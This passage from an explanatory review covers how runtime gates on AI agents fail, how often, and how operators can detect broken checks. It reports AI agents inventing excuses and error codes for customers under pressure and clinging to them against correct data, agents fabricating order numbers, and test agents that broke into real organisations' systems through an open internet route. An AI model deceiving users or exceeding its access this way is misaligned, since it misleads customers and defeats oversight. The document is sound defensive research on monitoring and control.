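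Those experiments used GPT-4o in five simulated bank roles: customer billing, mortgages, staff helpdesk, compliance and fraud. Software blocked the one step that the customer wanted, such as opening the billing records, while a second model played an increasingly frustrated customer. Nine levels of pressure, numbered 0 to 8, gradually removed the agent's honest ways out:

- Levels 1 to 3 threatened the agent with replacement, permitted "plausible explanations" and hinted at fabrication.
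- Level 4 added alerts that discouraged it from disclosing data.
- Level 5 removed the billing data and stopped the agent from dropping its role.
- Level 6 ruled out company policy as a reason.
- Level 7 forbade it to take back earlier claims and supplied examples, along with fragments of error messages.
- At level 8, the customer challenged the agent's story with contrary evidence.

In 360 turns at levels 0 to 3, Rodríguez and colleagues counted no fabrications. The agent's other responses included leaking data 62 times and dropping its role 26 times. At level 5, its prompt mentioned only a screen that was still loading, but the agent told a customer that an "audit restriction" was holding up the account, and later that a hand-off between two systems was delayed. At level 7, it turned a cut-off fragment into "ERROR 502: Gateway Timeout" and explained to the customer what the code meant.

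The behaviour varied across eight longer sessions in the billing role. The table gives the number of turns, out of 60, that contained a fabrication in two sessions of each kind.

| | Customer who holds the agent to its promises | Customer who asks technical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Level 5 | 8 and 1 | 5 and 0 |
| Level 7 | 30 and 23 | 18 and 0 |

Fabrication occurred in six of the eight sessions and first appeared between turns 11 and 32, so a short test could easily miss it. In further sessions it appeared in all five roles at level 7 and in four at level 5. The exception was the compliance officer, whose formal manner allowed it to say truthfully "I am not authorised to comment" instead of inventing something.

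To find out whether the agent would stop once it had begun, the researchers put the correct balance and payment date into its context partway through a session. They ran one trial in each of six conditions.

| Level | Fabricated turns before the data arrived | What the agent did with the data | Fabricated turns afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | Used it | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | Acknowledged it but still blamed the system | 2 |
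| 5 | 3 | Ignored it | 5 |
| 5 | 6 | Ignored it | 8 |
| 7 | 2 | Ignored it | 12 |
| 7 | 5 | Ignored it | 14 |

The pattern suggests a point of no return, but six single trials can't establish one. At level 7, the agent had also been told not to take back earlier claims, so it was following instructions when it ignored the data.

Rodríguez and colleagues call the fabrication spontaneous, which seems too strong. Each level's prompt adds to the one before, so by level 5 the prompt had apparently already permitted plausible explanations and hinted at the strategy. The count is also uncertain, because the agent cited audit restrictions at level 4 that were not in its prompt, yet the study counts no fabrications at that level. The study tested one older model, in conversations longer than most customers would tolerate.

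The same conflict could arise in purchasing without anyone intending it. Suppose the company tells its agent to keep approval limits confidential, never to send employees to someone else, and always to give a reason for a delay. After the gate blocks the 62,000-euro order, the agent might say the supplier's system is down. The gate's log would be correct, but the employee would wait for a repair when the order only needed a manager's signature. The company could remove the conflict by letting the agent say "this order needs approval". If it wants to keep its limits secret, it could have the agent say "I can't place this order because of an internal rule", which is still true.

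### The "verifier tax"

Blocking may also reduce the number of tasks that agents finish. Dantas and colleagues call the "verifier tax", reported by Sah and colleagues, the most consequential single-study finding in their survey. By their summary, a check intercepted up to 94 per cent of forbidden actions, yet agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both correctly and safely in most settings. The original results don't show that enforcement reduced the rate of safe success, although the survey's table of evidence lists this as the finding.

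Sah and colleagues tested two small open models on 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, an earlier version of the benchmark used for the airline gates. They compared an agent working alone with a setup in which the same model also acted as a planner and as a verifier that checked each proposed step. The table shows the results for a verifier that had the policy's rules in its prompt. A success is safe if the run contains no policy violations.

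| Model and tasks | All successes, agent alone | All successes, with verifier | Safe successes, agent alone | Safe successes, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

The verifier never lowered the rate of safe success, which was already close to zero without it. Total successes hardly changed, apart from a small drop for GLM-4-9B on airline tasks. The most common violation was using an invented customer or order number, which agents also did without a verifier.

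The 94 per cent figure, for GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks, is hard to reconcile with the fact that nearly all the model's successful retail runs contained a violation. The software let a proposal through after three rejections in a row, but this happened in only 28 of the 1,980 runs with a verifier. Either the verifier missed many violations, or the audit also counted attempts that the verifier had blocked.

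According to Sah and colleagues, agents looped or stalled after nearly 85 per cent of interventions instead of finding a safe alternative. But these agents failed most tasks even without rejections. Runs with no rejections or tool errors succeeded 21.3 per cent of the time, compared with 18.7 per cent for runs in which the verifier rejected something. When a run had both a rejection and a tool error, the rate fell to 7.7 per cent. Fewer than 5 per cent of rejections were followed immediately by another, so long loops of rejections were rare.

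The study does demonstrate a computing overhead. Agents with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, though the planner accounted for part of the increase. Dantas and colleagues grade the verifier tax among their least certain claims.

He and colleagues provide better evidence of lost tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 53.5 per cent of their retail tasks without a guard, and between 35.1 and 44.7 per cent with each of three existing guards. The share of tasks completed without breaking a rule also fell, from 46.5 per cent to between 29.8 and 38.6 per cent. But some guards raised completion on their airline tasks, and the airline gates in *Reason Less, Verify More* raised success by about 12 percentage points.

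### Planning within the rules

He and colleagues built Soteria so that a blocked agent already has a permitted way forward. It works in three stages.

1. For each field of work, a language model translates the policy and the tool descriptions into formal rules, which people then correct.
2. For each request, the agent's model writes a plan with branches. A proof program tests whether every branch obeys the rules and whether the plan can get stuck. If the proof fails, the model receives the error and repairs the plan, up to eight times.
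3. As the agent works, a monitor checks each tool call against the rules. If it blocks a call, the agent gets the reason and the steps that remain in the plan.

In one example, an agent plans to cancel a booking without checking whether the customer has already flown. The proof program finds the missing check before the agent calls any tool. A plan can also include steps required after an action, such as reading a file back once the agent has written it. A gate that checks one call at a time can't ensure that the agent carries out these later steps.

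The test covered 207 tasks and four models. On average, Soteria succeeded on 47 per cent of tasks, compared with 27 per cent for the best alternative in each setting, the reported 1.7-fold improvement. It had no violations. The largest gain was on retail tasks with Claude Opus 4.6, where success rose from 46.5 to 90.4 per cent.

Soteria's monitor blocks calls that break the formal rules, and a task counted as a success only if the agent obeyed those same rules. The absence of violations therefore mostly shows that the monitor works as designed. If all completed tasks count, including those in which the agent broke a rule, Soteria still averages 47 per cent, but the best alternatives reach 40 per cent, so its advantage falls to a factor of about 1.2. On 43 tasks involving files, documents and command lines, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 18.6 per cent with Soteria and 30.2 per cent without a guard.

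The comparison also assumes that the 98 formal rules match the policies, so an action that breaks a policy but none of the rules counts as compliant. The researchers corrected some rules and added missing ones while auditing the results. The proofs depend on accurate descriptions of what each tool does, and plans can't contain loops.

The size of the gain is also uncertain, because the main results come from one attempt per task. He and colleagues later ran the airline tasks five times with GPT-5.4-mini, but allowed only three repairs per plan. Soteria averaged 50.8 per cent and AgentSpec, a monitor without a plan, 48.0, with overlapping confidence intervals. Soteria still had no violations, while AgentSpec averaged 4.4 per run. Planning also adds to the cost, because Soteria writes a new plan after each customer message. With Claude Opus 4.6, an airline task cost about 80 cents, compared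 with 32 cents without a guard.

For the purchasing agent, such a plan would get a quotation, ask for approval if the price is above 50,000 euros, and only then call create_po, so the gate would rarely have to block anything. The plan would also need a branch in which the manager refuses and the agent tells the employee.

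## How often do these failures occur in practice?

Nobody appears to have measured how often forbidden actions get past the runtime checks on deployed agents. Most published figures come from simulations or from tests that researchers built to provoke failures. Companies and users have reported real incidents, but these reports can't be used to calculate a rate.

### What a failure rate would need

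Suppose the purchasing agent's gate blocked 40 forbidden orders last year. To calculate its miss rate, the company also needs to know how many forbidden orders got through. If 10 did, the gate missed 10 out of 50, or 20 per cent, but if 160 did, it missed 160 out of 200, or 80 per cent. The log contains 40 blocks in both cases, because the gate records a missed order as permitted.

The company therefore needs to count the forbidden attempts and how many of them succeeded, and it needs a way to find those that went unnoticed. For example, an accountant could check a random sample of allowed orders against the policy. Orders placed through the browser would need a separate search.

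Records from ordinary work often cover only blocked calls. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (2026) describes a research project that keeps part of its code away from a coding agent. Over seven weeks in June and July 2026, the agent's software refused 64 calls. In 54 of them, the agent had chained several commands together and only one matched a rule, so the software refused the harmless commands too. The project can use these refusals to improve its rules, but can't calculate from them how often the software misses a forbidden call.

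Khan searched the public issue trackers of six agent frameworks for cases in which an approval, cancellation or timeout failed to stop execution, and found 13 clear incidents reported by other users. In six, a step ran again when the agent resumed after a pause. Five involved approvals requested in parallel, and in two the work continued after someone cancelled it. Khan treats the 13 as a lower bound, not a rate, because nobody knows how many runs the frameworks carried out. Most of the reports concern the framework with the largest public tracker.

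None of the 13 reports describes the main failure in Khan's own tests, where a parallel action goes ahead while a person is still deciding. The failure may be rare in practice, but the lack of reports is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen. Khan notes that operators may never learn that the action had already happened when they rejected it, or may blame the tool.

Incident databases depend on what companies disclose. In the OECD's public monitor of AI incidents, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) is a single entry, dated 1 September, covering events between April and July. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) counts the same events as three incidents across six test runs. The total is one, three or six, depending on the unit, and a chart based on entry dates would place all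 the events in September, more than a month after Anthropic stopped the tests.

### A simulation in which every violation is known

A simulation can count every violation because the program creates the orders and can identify which ones break the rules. In Besanson's simulation, runs of 1,000 orders averaged 26.8 violations of the 50,000-euro rule when the only safeguard was an audit afterwards, and had none when exact checks always ran.

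The figure of 26.8 follows from the chosen distribution of order amounts, which has a median of about 4,900 euros and puts about 2.7 per cent of orders above 50,000 euros. It is not an estimate of how often real purchasing agents attempt such orders. Besanson's design let no forbidden orders through, but neither did a plain if/else rule in front of the ordering tool or a general-purpose policy engine.

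Perfect checks did not eliminate every kind of breach. The simulation also sets a warning level of 475,000 euros for total spending in any 24 hours. Spending exceeded it about 937 times per run with the policy engine and 99 times with Besanson's post-action auditor, which slows later orders.

Besanson then added two kinds of error. Let *p* be the chance that the predicate misses a forbidden order, and *e* the chance that enforcement fails for some other reason, such as a monitor that is down. The gate stops the order only if neither error occurs. If the errors are independent, the chance of that is (1 − *p*)(1 − *e*). For *N* forbidden orders attempted,

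expected violations = *N* × [1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *e*)].

When both error rates are small, the part in square brackets is close to *p* + *e*. With *p* and *e* both at 5 per cent, the gate stops 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25 per cent of forbidden orders and lets through 9.75 per cent. Multiplying by 26.8 gives 2.6 violations per run. The table compares the formula with the simulation for this case and three others.

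| Predicate misses | Enforcement failures | Violations by the formula | Violations in the simulation (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.53 | 0.46 ± 0.20 |
| 5% | 5% | 2.61 | 2.50 ± 0.46 |
| 10% | 0% | 2.68 | 2.52 ± 0.50 |
| 10% | 5% | 3.89 | 3.66 ± 0.59 |

Besanson reports 11 combinations with some error, and the formula's prediction falls within the confidence interval for all of them. The combinations seem to share the same random draws, so these aren't 11 separate confirmations. Raising enforcement failures from zero to 1 per cent added exactly 0.26 violations at each of the four predicate error rates. The prediction is also slightly too high every time, which could be a single chance deviation repeated 11 times.

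### Violations still depend on attempts

The formula multiplies the error rate by the number of attempts, which contradicts Besanson's claim that violations depend on the first "rather than" the second. The simulation could not have revealed this because it used the same number of opportunities to break the rule in every combination of errors. Besanson does vary that number in a separate graph, but the graph assumes perfect checks, so violations stay at zero regardless of the number of attempts. Besanson is more accurate in a caveat elsewhere in the paper, which states that once checks can fail, violations no longer depend on the number of opportunities alone.

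If a company's purchasing agent goes from serving one department to serving ten similar ones, the company should expect ten times as many violations, even though the gate is no worse. Reducing attempts also reduces violations. Besanson says this is rarely possible without making the system less useful, but stating the limit in the agent's prompt has little downside.

Some models and tasks can create far more opportunities for failure than others. The fault that Khan found causes harm only if the model requests an action in parallel with one that needs approval. In tests on three tasks chosen to elicit such requests, GPT-4o caused a premature action in 133 of 300 runs, Llama 3.3 70B in 56, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 26 and a DeepSeek model in none. In another test, each task involved two independent actions, such as deploying software and notifying someone, and GPT-4o requested both at once in all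 500 runs. One company's failure rate would therefore be a poor guide to another's, even if both used the same framework.

### Errors that are not random

In the simulation, each order has an independent chance of an error. A real gate may instead work perfectly for months and then stop altogether. A 5 per cent failure rate could mean that enforcement fails for one order in twenty at random, or that the gate is off for the whole of one run in twenty. Both average 1.3 violations per run.

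With random failures, about three quarters of the runs contain at least one violation, so an auditor who examined one run at random would probably find a problem. With a complete outage, one run in 20 contains about 27 violations and the rest contain none, so the auditor would miss the problem 95 per cent of the time. The checks in Wu's assistant that tested nothing for months were failures of this second type.

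Assuming that errors are random also often overstates the danger of retries. If the gate had a fresh 14.5 per cent chance of letting the order through each time, an agent that tried up to three times would succeed 37.5 per cent of the time. But a fixed predicate that refused the order once would refuse it on every retry.

### How long missing controls went unnoticed

In July and August 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published accounts of failures in their own security tests. The software around the agents in these tests was supposed to block access to the open internet or restrict it to controlled routes. The accounts include dates, so they show how long a missing or faulty control can go unnoticed.

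Anthropic's case involved test machines run by Irregular, a company that evaluates AI systems. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the machines had internet access when Anthropic believed they had none. The earliest incident dates from April, but neither company knew about the open connection until late July, about three months later. Anthropic began looking on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own incident, and had identified all three incidents by the next day.

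The affected organisations hadn't raised the alarm either. Anthropic had reached two of the three when it published its account, and neither had detected the activity. According to Anthropic, testing every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

In OpenAI's case, the control existed. The test environment could restrict direct internet access while letting agents download software packages through an internal server, but flaws in that server opened a route to the internet. The dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published in August.

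| Date in 2026 | State of the control | Who noticed, and what they did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Internet reachable through a flaw in the package server | An internal team saw signs of it at around this time |
| 27 June | Package server compromised since the day before | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Package server down since late on 4 July | After a second alert, staff took it offline and added restrictions; tests resumed on 7 July |
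| 8 July | Internet reachable through another flaw | Nobody responded yet |
| 19 July | Still reachable | OpenAI detected suspicious activity and began the investigation that uncovered the breach |

Detection took 11 days measured from 8 July, or 54 days measured from 26 May. For several weeks of the longer period, some employees had seen part of the problem, so this was not a silent failure. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed, and failed to act on, several warning signs. In its own account, OpenAI largely agrees. It says that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and that the people leading incident response had not understood the significance of what others had seen. Hugging Face, whose systems were affected, had disclosed the breach on 16 July, three days before OpenAI detected anything suspicious.

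These cases are a poor guide to how often deployed gates fail. Both companies were testing what their models could do, so they had switched off safeguards that their products use. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the models were operating under reduced safeguards. Both companies say the safeguards in their products would have detected or blocked the behaviour. This is plausible, but each company is judging its own product.

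Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems, or about one in 23,500. This figure measures how often models broke in, which is different from how often the barrier failed. The barrier was missing in every run on a machine with an open connection, whatever the model did, and the six exclude runs in which a model reached the internet but did no harm there. Calculating how often the barrier failed would require the number of runs on misconfigured machines, which Anthropic's report does not give.

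Both accounts exist because the companies kept detailed records, searched them and chose to publish. A company that kept poor records might have had the same fault and found nothing to disclose.

### What bug reports and surveys count

The largest study of bugs in coding agents covers 3,864 reports. Zhang, Uddin and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools*, classified bugs in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI that had been closed by 12 December 2025. They traced 160 (4.1 per cent) to permissions and security:

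| Cause | Reports |
|---|---|
| An operation failed because it lacked the necessary permission | 85 |
| A security restriction blocked an action | 48 |
| The software mishandled sensitive data | 12 |
| Someone misused administrator rights | 8 |
| A service's role had the wrong permissions | 7 |

At least 133 of the 160 reports were about something that didn't run. This fits the expectation that users report false blocks and seldom notice misses, but it may also mean that false blocks are more common. Many of these reports probably concern the computer's own permissions rather than the agent's checks.

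Zhang and colleagues separately classified the reports by type of bug and labelled 66 (1.7 per cent) as security bugs. These include ways around a limit on which folders the agent may use, and destructive actions that went ahead without proper confirmation. Another 38 bugs arose because compaction removed important information.

The study probably undercounts failed gates. It includes only closed reports, and the researchers removed any they attributed to a user's misuse or configuration error, which could exclude failures caused by a badly written permission rule. In any case, a share of bug reports can't be converted into a share of actions. If the developers fixed a thousand display problems, security bugs would make up a larger share of the remaining reports without becoming more frequent.

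Some faults are also hard for users to recognise. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a catalogue of problems in the software around agents, lists conflicts between permission settings, but not how often they occur. For example, an old "always allow" or a hook that returns "allow" can override a newer ban. If this happened in the purchasing agent, finance could ban a supplier and see the ban in the settings, while orders still went through because of an employee's earlier approval.

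Surveys of configuration files measure how many gates have weaknesses, but not how often actions get past them. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* reports on a study of 1,709 lists of forbidden commands on GitHub, which found between 69.0 and 98.6 per cent of them incomplete, depending on the kind of gap. An incomplete list leads to a failure only if an agent runs one of the missing commands.

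*A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) analysed 10,008 public code repositories that contained configuration files for agents. Fewer than 1 per cent declared any permissions for the agent. The study describes this figure as indicative, partly because there is no standard way to write such permissions, and it rests on only 31 confirmed matches. The other agents may still have run with checks, since organisations may keep their rules outside public repositories. The study also found 702 groups of identical configuration files, each shared by at least two organisations. A mistake in a copied file could therefore cause the same failure in several organisations, which is another reason not to treat errors as independent.

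Outsiders can't fill these gaps from what developers publish. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) documented 30 widely used agents from public sources in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. They found no public information for 135 of 240 entries on safety, and they found safety evaluations of the agent itself, not just the underlying model, for only four agents. They asked the companies to correct the entries, but only four companies gave substantive comments. The index records what companies disclose, so a company with an empty entry may have run a test and kept it private.

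### From test results to rates in use

A test built to provoke failures produces a much higher failure rate than ordinary use. In *AgentGuard*, Dai and Wang (2027) gave Claude Code 100 programming tasks, three times each. The agent behaved abnormally in 69.0 per cent of runs, for example by inventing a result or carrying out an unsafe request. The rate fell to 26.7 per cent when the agent received written guidance based on earlier failures. This guidance only added text to the model's context and did not block any actions.

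Each task contained one step designed to cause trouble, and all the tasks came from a collection of documented failures. If one task in 100 contained such a step in daily work, and the agent never misbehaved otherwise, it would misbehave in about 0.7 per cent of tasks without guidance. The experiment can show that the guidance helped on these tasks, but predicting a rate in daily use would require counting how often such steps occur.

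### How much a clean test can rule out

A test may also find no failures even though the gate sometimes misses forbidden actions. If a gate misses forbidden actions at a rate *r*, the chance that it passes *n* independent trials without a miss is (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For a gate that misses 1 per cent, the chance of passing 300 trials is 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5 per cent. A clean result from 300 trials is therefore only just enough to rule out a miss rate above 1 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence. In general, a clean result from *n* trials rules out miss rates above roughly 3/*n* at that confidence.

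| Independent trials without a miss | Highest miss rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A gate that misses only 1 per cent of forbidden attempts can still let through many violations. A company that placed 100,000 orders a year with the mix in Besanson's simulation would see about 2,700 forbidden attempts, and the gate would let through about 27 of them.

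Khan built an external gate called SoundGate, which holds each action until a person decides, and repeated the tests of the four models with it. No action went ahead early in any of the 300 runs per model. Using a slightly different formula from the one used here, Khan puts the upper limit on the gate's miss rate at 1.3 per cent for each model. But a run tests the gate only if the model requests the dangerous combination of actions. The DeepSeek model never requested it, so its 300 runs would have been clean without the gate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 requested it in only 26 runs, and 26 clean runs are consistent with a miss rate of up to about 11 per cent. The four models together requested it in 215 runs, which gives a limit of about 1.4 per cent.

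Those runs also used only three tasks, so they may not be independent. If a fixed predicate correctly blocks one order for 62,000 euros, repeating the same order 300 times adds almost no information. Khan has better evidence for SoundGate than these runs. Automated proof tools verified a model of the gate's core, and the real code gave the same results as that model in 12 million test operations. Both results apply only to actions that pass through the gate.

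Ordinary use provides even fewer relevant trials. Suppose the purchasing agent makes 10,000 calls in a month, one in 1,000 is forbidden, and nobody finds a violation. The gate had only about ten calls to block, so a miss rate of up to 26 per cent remains plausible, even if somebody would have noticed every miss.

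## How can an operator find out that a check is not working?

A check that blocks nothing because the agent follows the rules leaves the same log as a check that has stopped testing anything. Operators can tell the two apart by breaking a rule on purpose to see whether the check blocks the action, or by comparing the check's log with a record kept by another system.

### Breaking a rule on purpose

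The most direct test is to send the gate an action it should block. The company puts a copy of the gate in front of a test version of the accounting system and requests a 62,000-euro order without approval. The log should show that the gate held the order, and the test accounting system should contain no such order. A gate left in a mode that only records its verdicts passes the first check but fails the second. The tester should also send an approved order for the same amount and confirm that it goes through, because a gate that blocks everything would pass both checks.

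Wu calls this "sabotage validation", and it exposed the 67 vacuous checks in Wu's assistant. Engineers can sabotage the gate as well as the order. They can stop the service that evaluates the rules or rename a field in the rules file, then see whether orders still go through.

These tests can find vacuous checks, verdicts that are never carried out, and predicates that are wrong in a case the tester thought to try. An order for 45,000 euros plus tax would expose the predicate that ignores tax, but only if the tester thinks to include tax. The test copy may also behave differently from the live system. Wu developed the assistant on Linux and ran it on a Mac, and a fix tested only on Linux broke twice in one day on the Mac.

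The live gate therefore needs tests too. A program could regularly request a 62,000-euro order from a supplier number reserved for testing. The accounting system would cancel any order to that supplier and alert an engineer, so an order that got past the gate would do no damage. The gate must have no special rule for the test supplier, or the test would only exercise that rule. The program should also submit its requests where the model's tool calls arrive. If it contacted the gate directly, the test would pass even when the agent's own calls no longer reached the gate.

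Suppose the test runs once an hour and the company places six orders an hour. A complete outage would then let through at most about six unchecked orders before a test detects it, compared with 336 in the seven-day outage described earlier. Intermittent faults take longer to find. If the gate fails on 5 per cent of orders at random, the company needs 59 tests for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a failure, or more than seven working days at eight tests a day. The program should withdraw each test order once the gate has held it. Otherwise the tests would take up 48 minutes of the managers' time every day.

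A live test covers only the route and the kind of order it uses, so it would miss purchases made through the browser, or a gate that crashes only on very long orders.

### Heartbeats

A heartbeat is a signal that a program sends at regular intervals to show that it is running. If the gate sends one every minute, an alarm can go off when the signal stops. The alarm has to be on a separate machine because a crashed gate can't report its own crash.

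A heartbeat reveals crashes quickly, but it doesn't show that the program is doing its job. Wu's audit program ran every day while 67 of its checks were empty. A heartbeat would be more useful if it included the number of decisions the program had made since the previous heartbeat. If the gate reports no decisions on a day when the agent placed 48 orders, the orders are bypassing the gate.

The alarm must also reach somebody. A component of Wu's system ran without its filter for five days and logged this, but nobody read the entry. The machine that watches for heartbeats can fail too. One remedy is to have it send a short message every morning to a person who will notice if the message doesn't come. People noticed about 70 per cent of Wu's silent failures, which is some reason to rely on them, but a person who gets the same message every day may stop looking for it.

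### Comparing the approved rules with the running ones

A program can also compare the rules the company approved with those the gate is using. Each running gate computes a fingerprint of its rules, a short code that changes if any character changes, and the program compares it with the fingerprint of the approved version. The comparison should include the gate's mode, the list of tools it covers and any standing approvals that override it. Wu's system has a similar program for scheduled jobs, model providers and long-running services. It compares the declared list of each with what the computer is set to run, and makes the two match.

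The fingerprint comparison has to include every copy of the gate. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists the trading firm Knight Capital among its cases of unvalidated deployment. In 2012 the firm installed new software on seven of its eight servers, and the eighth, which still had old code, sent out a flood of unintended orders. If one of a company's eight gates had the same fault and each live test went to a gate at random, the company would need 23 tests for a 95 per cent chance of reaching the faulty gate. Comparing all eight fingerprints would find it immediately.

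Matching fingerprints don't show that the rules are right, because the approved version may be out of date. Comparing files also wouldn't reveal a fault in the program that applies the rules, which was the problem with Wu's 67 checks.

### Auditing what each rule blocks

The audit of the airline gates in *Reason Less, Verify More* showed that good overall precision can hide one gate that is nearly always wrong. An operator can audit live records in the same way, by counting the blocks for each rule and reading a sample of them.

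*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) reports such counts for a gate of the same name. The gate stopped 1,702 tool calls on simulated airline, retail and telecom tasks. Of these, 534 were attempts to use a tool that the agent's policy did not permit, nearly all by telecom agents trying to operate the customer's own phone. Another 72 were stopped because of a software fault in handling prices, unrelated to the policy.

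The reasons for the blocks matter even more in the medical tasks of DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents. The gate refused to register the patients, so most later steps failed because the patient didn't exist. With the gate, the success rate of direct attacks fell from 53.8 to 14.2 per cent, which could be mistaken for good protection, but the completion rate of harmless medical tasks also fell, from 45.9 to 0.3 per cent.

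When a rule rarely blocks anything, the number of blocked calls doesn't show whether the rule works. For example, one rule requires an agent to read an order's status before changing the order, and it blocked one call in 1,140 retail runs. Agents may almost always read the status first, or the rule may miss most violations. An operator can find out by deliberately breaking the rule and checking whether the call is blocked.

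If a rule used to block orders often, a sudden stop is more informative. With the mix of orders in Besanson's simulation, an agent placing 48 orders a day would request about 1.3 forbidden ones. If the gate were intact, three working days without a block would happen by chance only about 2 per cent of the time. An alarm that goes off when blocks stop is slower than an hourly test, but it uses real orders, so it can also catch a change in how the agent places them. It can't distinguish a broken gate from an agent that has become better at following its prompt.

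### Comparing two records of the same orders

None of these methods reliably finds an action that never reached the gate. To find one, the company needs a record that doesn't depend on the gate. If the purchasing system shows that the agent's account placed 1,000 orders last month, and the gate's log contains 940 decisions, each matching a different one of those orders, then the other 60 orders went through unchecked.

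This result doesn't depend on the quality of the predicate, because even a gate that allowed everything would have written a decision for each order it received. The company also doesn't need to know which orders were forbidden, so it can run the comparison automatically every night. Someone can then read the 60 orders, sort them by route and check them against the policy, which takes six hours at six minutes per order.

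Comparing only the totals would be unreliable. If 20 of the 940 decisions were refusals with no matching order, only 920 of the 1,000 orders would have been checked, leaving 80 unchecked rather than the 60 that the totals suggest. The program therefore has to match each decision to its order and compare the amounts. Different kinds of mismatch indicate different faults.

| Gate's log | Purchasing system | Likely explanation |
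|---|---|---|
| No decision | Order for 62,000 euros | The order took a route around the gate |
| Allowed at 8,000 euros | Order for 62,000 euros | Someone or something amended the order after the check |
| Blocked | Order for 62,000 euros | Nothing carried out the verdict |
| Allowed at 8,000 euros | No order | The tool failed after the check |

The comparison measures the share of all orders that go unchecked, here 6 per cent. The share of forbidden orders that go unchecked could be very different, since the 60 unchecked orders might include all of the month's forbidden orders or none.

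The second record also has gaps. An order placed on a supplier's website appears in neither the gate's log nor the purchasing system. To find it, the company has to compare the orders with a later record, such as supplier invoices or bank payments. Records made later in the process include more orders, but the company has to wait longer for them. Comparing the gate's log with the purchasing system also misses the 54,000-euro order with tax, because both have matching entries for it.

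An operator can also inspect the results of an action straight away. In *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026), the agent examines its environment after a tool call to see whether something described in a rule has happened, such as a sensitive file ending up in an unprotected folder. This can catch harm that a gate failed to predict, and *AIR* reports detecting more than 90 per cent of incidents in tests. But each rule names the tool that triggers it, so the agent doesn't inspect actions taken through unlisted tools. The inspection also relies on the judgement of the same agent that caused the problem.

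### Besanson's audit checker

Besanson's audit program, which compares the trace with the specification, makes four passes over the trace. For the 62,000-euro order, they work like this:

| Pass | What the program tests |
|---|---|
| Coverage | The trace contains a result for the approval rule and for every other rule that applies to the order |
| Placement | The software evaluated the approval rule at a point allowed for its class, such as the gate |
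| Response | The rule fired, so the trace must show the declared response, which is to hold the order and send it to a manager |
| Attribution | The trace names the employee and agents behind the order, and they have some authority in common |

An auditing program can test every recorded action against every rule, so 1,000 orders and three rules require 3,000 tests. It needs only the trace and the specification, not access to the model or its prompts. It can find a skipped check, a rule evaluated only in the prompt, or an order that went ahead when it should have gone to a manager.

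Even a perfect result covers only recorded actions, so deleting records can never make a result worse. An empty trace passes all four tests. In the example with 1,000 orders, the program could approve all 940 recorded orders and report no discrepancies, although the other 60 went unchecked.

The four passes also don't test whether a verdict was correct. When a faulty predicate allows a forbidden order, the trace contains an evaluation that found no breach, so no response was required.

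Besanson's 50 simulated runs had exact predicates and no skipped checks, so the program had no faults to find. It reported none, which shows that it doesn't raise false alarms on correct traces, but not that it would detect a fault. An operator could test whether it would by deleting one evaluation from a copy of a trace and running the program on that copy.

An auditor can go further and recompute the verdicts. Sankar and colleagues replayed their recorded runs through the gate's rules and got the same verdict for all 7,720 decisions. In the purchasing system, recomputing would expose an evaluation that recorded "passed" without running any test. It wouldn't expose a wrong rule, because the second computation would use the same rule.

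### Vacuity in model checking

In the 1990s, hardware designers found that a design could pass a check without the check testing anything. They used model checking, in which a program tests whether every possible run of a design obeys a rule. If the rule is that every request gets an answer, a design in which no request can ever arrive will pass. In 1997 Beer, Ben-David, Eisner and Rodeh of IBM called such results vacuous. In their experience, about 20 per cent of rules passed vacuously when designers first checked a new piece of hardware, and a vacuous pass always pointed to a real problem.

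An operator can test a check by changing part of the rule and seeing whether the result changes. Suppose a company requires an approval for every order above 50,000 euros, and all of last month's orders pass the check. The company then replaces "has an approval" with a condition that no order can meet. If the rule still passes, the record contains no order above 50,000 euros, so the original pass was not evidence that large orders were approved. The company may have placed only small orders that month, or a new version of the accounting system may be reporting amounts in thousands, so that a 62,000-euro order arrives at the gate as 62.

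To check for another fault, the company lowers the limit to zero in a copy of the gate and reruns last month's orders. Every unapproved order should now break the rule. If they all still pass, the gate isn't using the rule at all, which was the fault in Wu's 67 checks. Both tests use recorded orders, so they place no purchases and can run every night.

A predicate can react to both changes and still be wrong. The predicate that reads the net amount would block everything at a limit of zero but still allow the 54,000-euro order at the real limit.

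### LeanGuard

Two recent gates come with computer-checked proofs. Both are written in Lean, a programming language that also supports mathematical proofs, and a small program verifies each step of the proofs.

LeanGuard checks an agent's tool calls against rules about current facts and earlier events. A software adapter between LeanGuard and the company's database supplies the facts. The three policies for the airline, retail and telecom tasks contain 45 rules, which a language model drafted from the written policies and people corrected.

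Sankar and colleagues prove that, for any policy and any history, the gate allows a call exactly when the policy's formal meaning permits it and no rule produced an error. The gate blocks the call if data is missing or unreadable. The proof therefore rules out a class of faults in the code that applies the rules, such as treating an empty verdict or a swallowed error as an "allow".

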